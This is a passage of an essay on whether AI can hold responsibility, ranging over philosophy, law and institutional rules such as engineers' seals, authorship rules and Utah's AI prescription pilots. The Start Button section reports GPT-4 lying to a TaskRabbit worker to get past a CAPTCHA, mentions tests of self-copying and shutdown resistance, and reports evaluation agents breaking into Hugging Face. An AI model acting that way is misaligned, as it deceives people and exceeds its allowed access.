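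So the fourth step depends on whose purposes count. An employer wants someone to instruct and, if necessary, dismiss. A client wants someone to complain to, and a court needs a defendant. Clients can complain to the company behind an AI, and courts can order that company to pay, so both can get part of what they want even if the AI has no standing.

### What keeps a role-holder careful

Inside an organisation, accountability starts with delegated authority. The partners of an engineering firm might let an engineer approve house designs by herself but keep the approval of schools and bridges for themselves. Her name goes on each file she approves, so anyone with a question knows whom to ask. Over the years the partners and clients learn how reliable she is. If she does badly, the partners can narrow her authority, pass her over for promotion or dismiss her.

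Firms can copy some of this for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose that smaller companies write a one-page charter for every agent, listing its purpose, what it may and may not do, its human owner and how to shut it down. The agent would work under its own identity, with limited permissions that the company can revoke. Koch and Wellbrock also cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. Naming an owner is of little use in such a company, because nobody can tell which mistakes she should answer for. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real firms.

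The charter gives an agent delegated authority and a named owner, but nothing to lose. That matters because the partners can't watch every calculation. Economists call it an agency problem when the person doing the work knows how careful she has been and the people paying her mostly don't. One remedy is career concerns, meaning that good work now improves her reputation with employers and clients, and so her future pay, even if her present salary doesn't depend on it.

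Suppose that properly checking a year's drawings takes an engineer time and trouble that she values at $6,000. If she skips the checks, the chance that a serious mistake comes to light rises from 1% to 6%, and she would lose her licence over such a mistake. Without the licence she would earn $30,000 a year less for the ten years until she retires, a total loss of $300,000, ignoring interest. Skipping the checks saves her $6,000 but costs her 5% of $300,000 on average, which is $15,000, so she should do them even if she cares only about money.

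More generally, careful work pays when

*q* × *L* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of taking care, *L* is the future income at stake, and *q* is how much carelessness raises the chance of losing it. With these numbers, the engineer is financially better off taking care only if she has more than $120,000 at stake, or four years' worth. In her last year before retirement she has only $30,000 to lose, so skipping the checks would cost her $1,500 on average and save her $6,000. The firm then has to rely on her conscience, or on something else she could lose, such as part of her pension.

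An AI has no future income, so its *L* is zero. Its owners can retrain it or switch it off, but whether that prospect makes it more careful depends on how its developer trained it. The developer does have income to lose, but one unhappy client might cost a large AI company very little.

A defender of capability definitions could reply that this proves nothing about the machine. People threaten the engineer with the loss of her licence because they can't inspect her diligence directly. If they can test how careful an AI is before they use it, they don't need a threat, just as they don't need one for a calculator. This seems right for work that is easy to check and similar to the tests. It is less convincing for roofs, where a design error may stay hidden for twenty years, although the threat to the engineer may not work there either, since she may have retired by then.

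Reputation also works differently for software. The blogger dr0l3, in *The limits of AI* (March 2026), argues that suing works because a person or company is unique and continuous over time, whereas the instances of a model are exact copies that its developer can alter or replace. Copying is partly an advantage, because thousands of copies could build up a longer record in a month than an engineer does in a career. But that record becomes a much weaker guide once the developer releases a new version, and if the model has a fault, all the copies probably have it.

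### Causing a result and answering for it

"Responsible" can describe the cause of an outcome or the party who has to answer for it. A branch that falls on a car is responsible for the damage only in the first sense. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility: having a task, having the skill for it, having the authority to decide, having a duty to see that things go well, causing an outcome, owing others a justification, deserving blame or praise, and owing compensation. An AI can clearly have a task and cause an outcome. The view that human-level means being able to hold responsibility is mostly about authority, justification and compensation.

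Lima and colleagues ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. Participants judged humans and AI systems, which advised on bail in the first survey and decided it in the second. They blamed the AI about as much as the human and expected both to justify their decisions, but they were less inclined to assign the AI the task, the authority or the duty of supervision. This fits the standing view fairly well, since people were more willing to blame an AI than to put it in charge. But participants also rated whether each agent had the necessary skills, and those ratings were also lower for the AI. Some participants in 2021 may have doubted that the AI was competent.

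Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it for a system that operates without a prompt at every step. Moral philosophers who follow Kant use it for a person's capacity to act on principles that she has considered and made her own. An agent that deletes a company's live database without being told to is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Medsker and Virmani would look for responsibility among the people who set its permissions, trained it and put it to use.

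Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this search will sometimes find nobody responsible. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. With ordinary products, it is usually clear who had control. The owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

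Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face cases in which it can't justly hold anyone responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap.

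For a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check the machine's output and answer for it. He says nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. This is true in his example but not in general. The town has an engineer, and the AI is still useful to her if checking its drawings takes less time than making them. Matthias has a stronger case for machines that work too fast or use too much information for anyone to supervise, such as the software that directs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

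That case also limits what sanctions can do, because standing keeps people careful only when they have some control over the work. If the engineer can't tell good output from bad, her care makes no difference to the chance of failure, so *q* is zero. No penalty, however large, would then make checking worth her while, though a large enough one might make her refuse to sign at all.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described only one gap, in which nobody deserves the blame. They add three more. A doctor may be unable to explain an AI's diagnosis to her patient. Citizens may get no explanation from officials who rely on a contractor's software. The people who design or use a system may not realize or care that preventing harm is their job. These gaps can occur separately. For example, a hospital could compensate a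 patient and still have nobody who can say why the diagnosis was wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produced responsibility gaps long before machine learning. When dozens of officials each contribute a little to a bad decision, it may be impossible to blame any of them fairly, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. So employing people doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for the result. They still think the gaps are worth closing, partly because, as in the engineer example, people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm.

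Philosophers disagree about how much of a problem responsibility gaps are. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept the gaps without much concern, and those who are concerned. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than the second group and argues that some gaps are welcome. This view has some appeal when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, since a doctor who chose between them might blame herself for years. But the families would probably still want somebody to explain how the hospital chose. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the debate to older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much reactions such as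 resentment matter.

### The Start Button argument

The gap Matthias describes is in human responsibility, which leaves open whether a sufficiently capable machine could hold the responsibility instead. Calderonio argues in *The Start Button Problem* (2025) that no machine with today's architecture could, because what such machines do doesn't count as action.

Calderonio begins with a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. The testers had given it hints but hadn't told it to lie. He thinks that if the lie was GPT-4's own action, GPT-4 should be responsible for it.

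To show why it wasn't, Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. Usually it builds the car as designed. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute out of other parts, so the finished car differs from the blueprint. He denies that the robots decided anything, even though nobody foresaw the substitution and it may seem harsh to blame the person who pressed the button. The robots were carrying out a program that included the ability to adapt, and they couldn't have declined to start.

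Calderonio imagines a factory that can build any object a person requests, which he says would fit the definition of AGI. Even this factory would need somebody to press the button and name the object. He therefore accepts that AI systems can be general but doubts that they can be agents.

One objection is that people respond to triggers too. Calderonio replies that an alarm clock may wake a man automatically, but the man can stay in bed, and he would do something that day even if no alarm rang. A programmer could let an AI refuse instructions at random, but Calderonio thinks the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the machine's. Similarly, he argues that when a manager delegates a job, the employee who accepts it takes on part of the responsibility along with the power. A program can't accept or decline a job, so all the responsibility stays with the person who started the program.

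The point about acceptance captures part of how jobs work, since people usually agree to take a post and can resign from it. The start button seems less important. Nobody chooses to be born, and parents and teachers shape what a person will later refuse, yet people still hold adults responsible for their actions. Calderonio replies that children outgrow their parents' control, whereas an AI always needs an activation. But once started, an agent can go on responding to events for months, much as an employee does, and the initial activation doesn't obviously settle whether what it does later counts as action.

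Calderonio also suggests that GPT-4 failed to copy itself or resist shutdown because only living things can do so. This failure is weak evidence for the claim, because GPT-4 would also have failed if it simply lacked the skill.

His argument is more persuasive when applied to people. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, Calderonio says, the commander who launched it chose to do so and could foresee that it might make mistakes. By the same reasoning, whoever started OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in July has to answer for the break-in at Hugging Face, even if nobody intended the agents to attack it.

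Matthias would disagree. In a footnote, he considers a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts malfunction, and says that this statistic doesn't help to assign responsibility. He and Calderonio differ on whether it is enough to foresee that some error will happen, or whether one must foresee the particular error. Calderonio seems closer to ordinary practice, in which people answer for risks they knowingly took. A driver who speeds past a school can be held responsible for hitting a child without having known which child would step out. But the person who presses the button can explain only why she started the machine, while an engineer who drew the roof herself can also explain why she put the column where she did, which a client may well want to know.

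A program may also keep starting an agent every morning years after the person who set it up has left the company. Calderonio concedes that he finds such cases difficult, because harm that appears long after the activation doesn't fit the usual categories of intent, fault and causation. Organisations partly solve this by attaching responsibility to a post, so that when the agent's owner leaves, her successor takes over the agent along with the rest of the job. A charter that names the agent's owner is therefore more useful than a record of who started the agent.

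### Journals and the Linux kernel

Some institutions already refuse to give an AI a role because it can't answer for its work. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) said that journals can't list AI tools as authors because the tools can't take responsibility for a paper. It added that AI tools aren't legal persons, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group of bioethics editors, say the usual argument for such a ban is accountability.

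The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a more detailed test. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the research
- drafting the paper or revising it critically
- final approval of the version that the journal publishes
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work

This list illustrates the second half of the role argument, because no contribution, however large, is enough without the fourth condition, accountability. Claude Fable 5.2, which wrote a 182-page economics paper for Mollick, would fail that condition however good the economics turned out to be. Accountability isn't enough by itself either, so a department head who only obtained the money and supervised the group isn't an author. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*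 keeps the ban and makes people responsible for whatever they submit.

Levy (2024) objects in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that many human authors would fail this test. The statistician on a large medical trial may not understand the hypothesis, and the doctors who recruited the patients may not understand the statistics. In some collaborations nobody, including the lead author, can vouch for the whole paper. AI systems already do work that would earn a person co-authorship at some journals, such as raising objections to an argument and answering them.

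Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop the accountability requirement, in which case he thinks they may have to admit that AIs already deserve to be authors. They could enforce it strictly and strip many people of authorship. Or they could require each author to answer only for her own contribution. The third option would change current practice least, and it would still exclude AI, because Levy agrees that AIs can't take responsibility even for their own part. His objection therefore damages the standing view less than his paper's title suggests, but it does show that the view should require no more responsibility than people actually take.

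The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of a widely used operating system, has a similar rule for code. Contributors end each change with a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, on the grounds that only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI's code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

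This document requires an AI that finds a bug to write a fix as well, because an assistant that can find a bug can almost always fix it. The AI must also try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, test the fix and write a detailed explanation of it, but it may not send anything itself. So the kernel's developers expect the AI to do nearly all of the technical work, and their ban on signing has nothing to do with the quality of its code.

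The rule puts a person's name on each patch, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers insisted on human accountability for every patch. Sasha Levin agreed to write the policy but did not commit to enforcing it. A contributor could presumably sign an AI's patch after a quick glance. She might be deterred by the prospect that maintainers will trust her less next time, the same mechanism that kept the engineer doing her checks.

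### A definition or a limit on delegation

COPE, ICMJE and the kernel's developers were deciding who may be an author or sign a patch, not defining human-level AI. ICMJE could accept that a model does research as well as any scientist and still keep its rule.

Most of the other writers who stress accountability also treat it as a limit on how far people should delegate. Dr0l3, the clearest example, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will be able to do everything people can do cognitively, and then argues that a human must still answer for it. Since one person can understand only so much of the work she oversees, accountability limits how quickly an organisation can hand over its work. Better monitoring tools would raise the limit without removing it. Koch and Wellbrock likewise recommend that smaller firms let agents handle standard cases and pass the exceptions to a person. Medsker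 and Virmani want to keep responsibility with humans, and they object to calling AI autonomous but not to calling it capable.

Calderonio comes closer to a definition. He finds that published accounts of AGI generally require agency as well as generality, and he denies that AI has any agency. Taken strictly, this would mean that no present system could be AGI, whatever its test scores. But he also says that the factory that can build anything fits the definition, and he ends by discussing who is responsible when such a system causes harm. His argument supports a limit on what machines can be held responsible for more clearly than it supports a new meaning for "AGI".

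The Hornet, a newsletter by a chief executive who also researches AGI, set out the most explicit scheme in a special edition shortly after Brockman's and Huang's claims in September 2026. The scheme divides AGI into four thresholds, each harder to reach than the one before. AGI 1 is the ability to reason and combine knowledge, and AGI 2 is the ability to act in the world and produce results. AGI 3 requires an inner life, especially consciousness. AGI 4 requires social, cultural and moral behaviour. The newsletter concludes that AI has reached AGI 1, has a long way to go on AGI 2, only imitates AGI 3 and has made no progress towards AGI 4.

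AGI 4 resembles standing, and the newsletter lists the ability to take responsibility among the things AI lacks. But moral behaviour is different from standing. A machine could behave impeccably for years without holding a licence that could be revoked, while an engineer's seal is valid even though she may be selfish and rude. The ladder also makes consciousness a step towards the last threshold, but companies hold contracts and pay damages without anyone supposing that they are conscious. The scheme's author has said that the underlying research is still in peer review.

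None of these writers defines human-level AI simply as AI that can hold responsibility. Others may have, but here the definition has to be drawn from the role argument. An AI would be human-level in a role if it does the work as well as the people who normally hold that role and can also answer for the work as they do. Both conditions are necessary, so neither a licence nor better drawings would be enough alone.

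How much standing an AI needs would depend on the role, as it does for people. An AI might count as a human-level menu translator long before it counted as a human-level court interpreter, even if it translated equally well in both roles.

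## Where the law requires a human to sign or hold office

Anyone may do most paid work, such as translating a menu, with or without a machine, although a court may order someone to pay if it goes badly. For some jobs, however, the law requires a person to sign the work or hold the post. These requirements vary widely. An engineer who seals drawings tells the building office how she produced them, a patent application names whoever had the idea, and a company director takes office without certifying anything about her competence.

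### Seals, audit reports, court papers and prescriptions

An engineer who seals the drawings for a school roof vouches for how they were produced as well as for their soundness. In Texas, under section 137.33 of the state engineering board's rules, the seal assures anyone who uses the drawings that the named engineer did the work or directly supervised it. The board defines direct supervision to include significant control over the work while it is going on. So if an AI gives her a finished set of drawings, it isn't clear that she may seal them, even if she finds nothing wrong. Her case for sealing them would be stronger if she had chosen the design criteria, run the important calculations herself and changed whatever she disagreed with. If a firm used AI to replace eight of its ten engineers, the remaining two might therefore have to direct all the drawing instead of approving it at the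 end.

If she seals careless drawings, the board can fine her or suspend or revoke her licence, and the school can sue her or her firm for negligence.

In an audit report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view of its finances. The auditor is usually a firm, but section 503 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the individual who led the audit to sign in her own name on the firm's behalf. Under section 504, she takes on no extra civil liability merely by signing, so a client that lost money because of a careless audit would normally sue the firm. The signer can still be punished personally. She commits a crime under section 507 if she knowingly or recklessly causes the report to include something materially misleading, and the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, can fine her or stop her from signing audits.

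Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers in US federal courts to sign their filings. By filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that the legal arguments have a basis in law and that the factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. In Mata v. Avianca, two lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, since they stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. People without a lawyer may sign their own filings, so the person responsible under Rule 11 need not have any legal expertise.

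US federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. By signing, a doctor indicates that she judged the drug suitable for this patient. If it wasn't, the patient can sue her for malpractice, and the state can take action against her licence. Some states have begun to exclude machines explicitly. Since 1 January 2026, Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would instead let an AI count as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it.

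### Company directors

Section 155 of the Companies Act requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. The other directors may be companies, but an AI system can't fill those seats either, because it is neither a human being nor a company. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule requiring nearly all directors to be human, but ministers had still not brought it into force a decade later. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person.

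These requirements have little to do with competence. British directors don't have to pass an examination or show that they understand accounts. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national company register, but this check doesn't assess their ability.

A British director owes the company reasonable care, skill and diligence, and can't escape this duty by leaving everything to a colleague or a computer. A court can order a director who breaches it to compensate the company, and can disqualify her from being a director for up to 15 years. Delaware directors owe similar duties, but section 102(b)(7) allows a company's charter to protect them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders in a company with such a clause therefore can't make a careless director pay damages, even though every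 director is human.

Neither place prevents a board from using AI. A human director could read an AI's recommendation every month and vote for it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, employees and outside experts. It describes the experts as persons, so it is uncertain whether a board that followed an AI's advice would get the same protection.

### Inventors and authors

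Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor and said no human had invented them. In August 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him in Thaler v. Vidal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 under the Patents Act 1977. It also rejected his argument that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine.

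Neither court found that DABUS was incapable of inventing anything. The British judges accepted Thaler's account for the purposes of the appeal, and said they were interpreting a statute, not deciding whether machine-made inventions ought to be patentable. The rulings therefore provide almost no evidence about AI's abilities, though people often cite them as if they did.

Both rulings still stand, but neither rules out patents for people who invent things with AI's help. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool and bases inventorship on whether a human conceived the invention.

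An American inventor has to swear that she believes she is the original inventor. If she lies, she can face a fine or up to five years in prison, and naming the wrong inventor can invalidate the patent unless someone corrects the error. But she doesn't promise that the invention works well. If she patents a food container and the one a manufacturer builds leaks, she doesn't owe the customers anything just because her name is on the patent.

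Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. The appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled in March 2025 that the author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that a surviving spouse can inherit some of the author's rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

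If a computer generates a work without a human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. That person can therefore hold the rights to a picture without claiming to have drawn it. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people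 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

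An overseer doesn't usually sign anything. If the oversight is inadequate, regulators can fine the company that supplied or used the system up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The Act has no separate penalty for the employee who oversaw the system.

A person who oversees an AI system can still be liable under other laws. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" because she absorbs the blame for a system that other people designed. A rule that requires a human overseer can therefore give the public someone to punish, whether or not that person could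 have prevented the harm.

### When nobody signed

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The answer, which no employee had written or approved, was wrong, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), the tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Mondaq's *It was my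 chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another. Moffatt, the claimant, received C$812.02, of which about C$650 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada would probably have lost even if a human clerk had given Moffatt the same bad advice as the chatbot, because employers generally have to pay for the mistakes their employees make at work.

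As Business Law Today points out, Moffatt's case came before a tribunal, not a court, so it carries little weight as a precedent. It was also an easy case because one company ran the website and made the money. If a hospital buys software from one company that uses another company's model, an injured patient might not know whom to sue. Htin notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive helps such claimants. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that an AI caused the harm, a court can presume that it did unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

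So a victim can often get compensation without a human signature. But nobody at Air Canada stood to lose a licence over the chatbot's answer, and the company could decide for itself whether to discipline whoever set up the chatbot.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has let an AI do part of a doctor's job. Under a 2024 law, the state can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI product. The first medical test allows Doctronic, a telehealth company, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health, then decides whether a renewal is appropriate. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it has to pass complicated cases to a doctor.

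The pilot has three phases, with less human checking in each. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first phase was originally planned to end after 250 patients, but the state later required each group of medications to reach 250 prescriptions separately.

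In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and recommended suspending the pilot. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The state's early progress report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits after about three months. Because doctors were still approving every renewal, those months showed little about how safe the AI would be by itself.

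The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every renewed prescription and approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. A physician who reviews a renewal is vouching for a decision about a patient, but in the third phase she may be vouching only for the procedure that produced the decision and may never know about the patient.

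It is also unclear how much she risks. The same page assures patients that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 though it is titled a draft, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against some of Doctronic's doctors. This applies to a doctor who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the promise seems to matter most in the later phases, when the AI works with the least supervision.

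The contract doesn't protect Utah's named prescriber or Doctronic from lawsuits. Harmed patients keep every legal remedy, and Doctronic has to cover the state's losses from any claim arising from the pilot. The state requires companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. The prescriber is thus in nearly the opposite position to the British auditor, whose signature exposes her to discipline but adds no civil liability.

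It is unclear how a court would divide the blame. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, a health law professor, as saying that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She added that most of the roughly 190 medications in the pilot were low-risk.

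Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Putting a licensed doctor's name on every prescription probably also helps meet the federal requirement, though Quarles asks whether pharmacies in other states can treat an AI renewal as valid.

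In October 2026, Utah extended the experiment by allowing an app from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app can move to lighter supervision only if its prescriptions agree with the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and it never misses a case it should have sent straight to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

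These pilots give an AI some delegated authority but no licence. Utah can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and the state had said it would have to decide on any extension. If the state ends a pilot because of mistakes, the company loses the business.

### An English law firm

Garfield.Law helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court in England and Wales. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm. The SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services.

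Calling Garfield an "AI-only" law firm is a little misleading. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that it had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister. The AI takes a step only after the client approves it, and it isn't allowed to suggest relevant case law, which language models are especially prone to inventing.

Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance. If Garfield gave a client bad advice, the client could sue the firm. The regulator could also take action against the solicitors, who might lose the right to practise. The client's approval of each step doesn't seem to change this, since a client who needs help with a legal claim can't be expected to spot a legal mistake.

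England applied the ordinary arrangement for a law firm to work by software, so it didn't need to suspend its rules as Utah did. Solicitors already answer for work by trainees and paralegals, and they answer for the AI's work in the same way. The AI can therefore draft a claim without being a solicitor, as a paralegal can.

### Albania's minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts and make them free of corruption.

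Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, which excludes software. President Bajram Begaj's decree instead gave Rama responsibility for setting up Diella and making it work. Rama holds the office and answers to parliament. A company that lost a contract because of Diella would presumably still have to challenge the public body buying the goods. Diella is a much weaker exception than Utah's pilots, which suspended rules that would have kept the AI from acting.

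### Quality, or someone to answer

| Rule | What it does for quality | Who answers if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal, Texas | Requires a qualified engineer to do or direct the work | The engineer and her firm |
| Audit report, UK | Requires a qualified auditor to lead the audit | The firm in a lawsuit; the signer through discipline or prosecution |
| Court filing, US | Requires a reasonable inquiry | The signer, and often her firm |
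| Prescription, US | Requires a licensed practitioner's judgement | The practitioner |
| Human director, UK and Delaware | Very little | The director, subject to Delaware's protection for carelessness |
| Human inventor or author | Nothing | Nobody for poor quality; the signer for a false oath |
| Human oversight, EU | Requires competent people who can intervene | The company that supplied or used the system |

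Licensed signatures serve two purposes, since an examination keeps out people who can't do the work and the licence gives those who pass something to lose. Rule 11 also serves both, though more weakly when people represent themselves. The requirement for human directors mainly ensures there is someone to sue or disqualify. Article 14 mainly aims to prevent harm, and its fines fall on companies. The Thaler rulings serve neither purpose, since they settle who can own an invention or a picture.

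If a rule exists only so that there is someone to sue, a company can fill that role, because it can pay damages and usually has more money than a person. Moffatt got his refund this way. A rule enforced by prison or the loss of a career does require a human, at least for now. Where a signature is meant to keep out bad work, a sufficiently reliable machine could weaken the case for requiring one, and Utah is testing this. If the AI keeps agreeing with the doctors, Utah may reasonably stop asking them to check every renewal. Their names would then serve mostly to give patients a doctor to sue, and the state has already promised not to discipline doctors for letting their names be used.

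## Do organisations keep people for their skill or for their responsibility?

Utah's pilot needs doctors partly because the law requires a licensed prescriber. Most employers face no such rule, yet they still employ people alongside AI. One explanation is that the AI's work is still worse, at least in some parts of the job. If so, organisations keep people because AI hasn't reached the human level in the sense that capability definitions use. The other explanation is that organisations want somebody who can answer for the work, and would keep that person even if the AI did it equally well. In that case, a person's standing to take responsibility would matter independently of their skill.

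The evidence so far suggests that organisations keep people more for their skill than for their responsibility. In a test of AI research, the work clearly wasn't good enough. Hospitals keep radiologists largely because the software falls short, although regulators and insurers would stop many hospitals from replacing them anyway. A software company that was free to drop human review dropped much of it.

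### How to tell the two apart

Suppose a clinic has software that reads scans and also pays a radiologist $30 to read each one. Call her fee *w*. Let *d* be the average cost, per scan, of the extra errors that would get through without her. Let *s* be the extra cost of having nobody to answer for the reading, such as a penalty, a gap in the clinic's insurance or patients who go elsewhere. The clinic gains by keeping her if

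*d* + *s* > *w*

If *d* is $40, her skill is reason enough to keep her. If better software cuts *d* to $5, she is worth her fee only if *s* is more than $25. People who stress responsibility claim that *s* is often large enough to keep someone in her job when *d* is close to zero.

The best evidence would be a case where the need for a person's skill changed but the need for their responsibility didn't, or the reverse. If an insurer began to cover scans that no doctor had read, and a clinic let its radiologist go without changing its software, the clinic must have been keeping her for her responsibility. If the software improved while the rules and insurance stayed the same, and the clinic then let her go, it was keeping her for her skill. In practice the two needs tend to change together, because an insurer will charge less to cover more accurate software.

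The radiologist may also stay because she has other duties, because cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them, or because the clinic doesn't know how large *d* is. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and others on companies that had built advanced experimental agents but didn't put them into production, because human checking was the only way they trusted to verify the output. Those companies needed people with the skill to inspect the agents' work, even if that work was excellent.

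### Radiology

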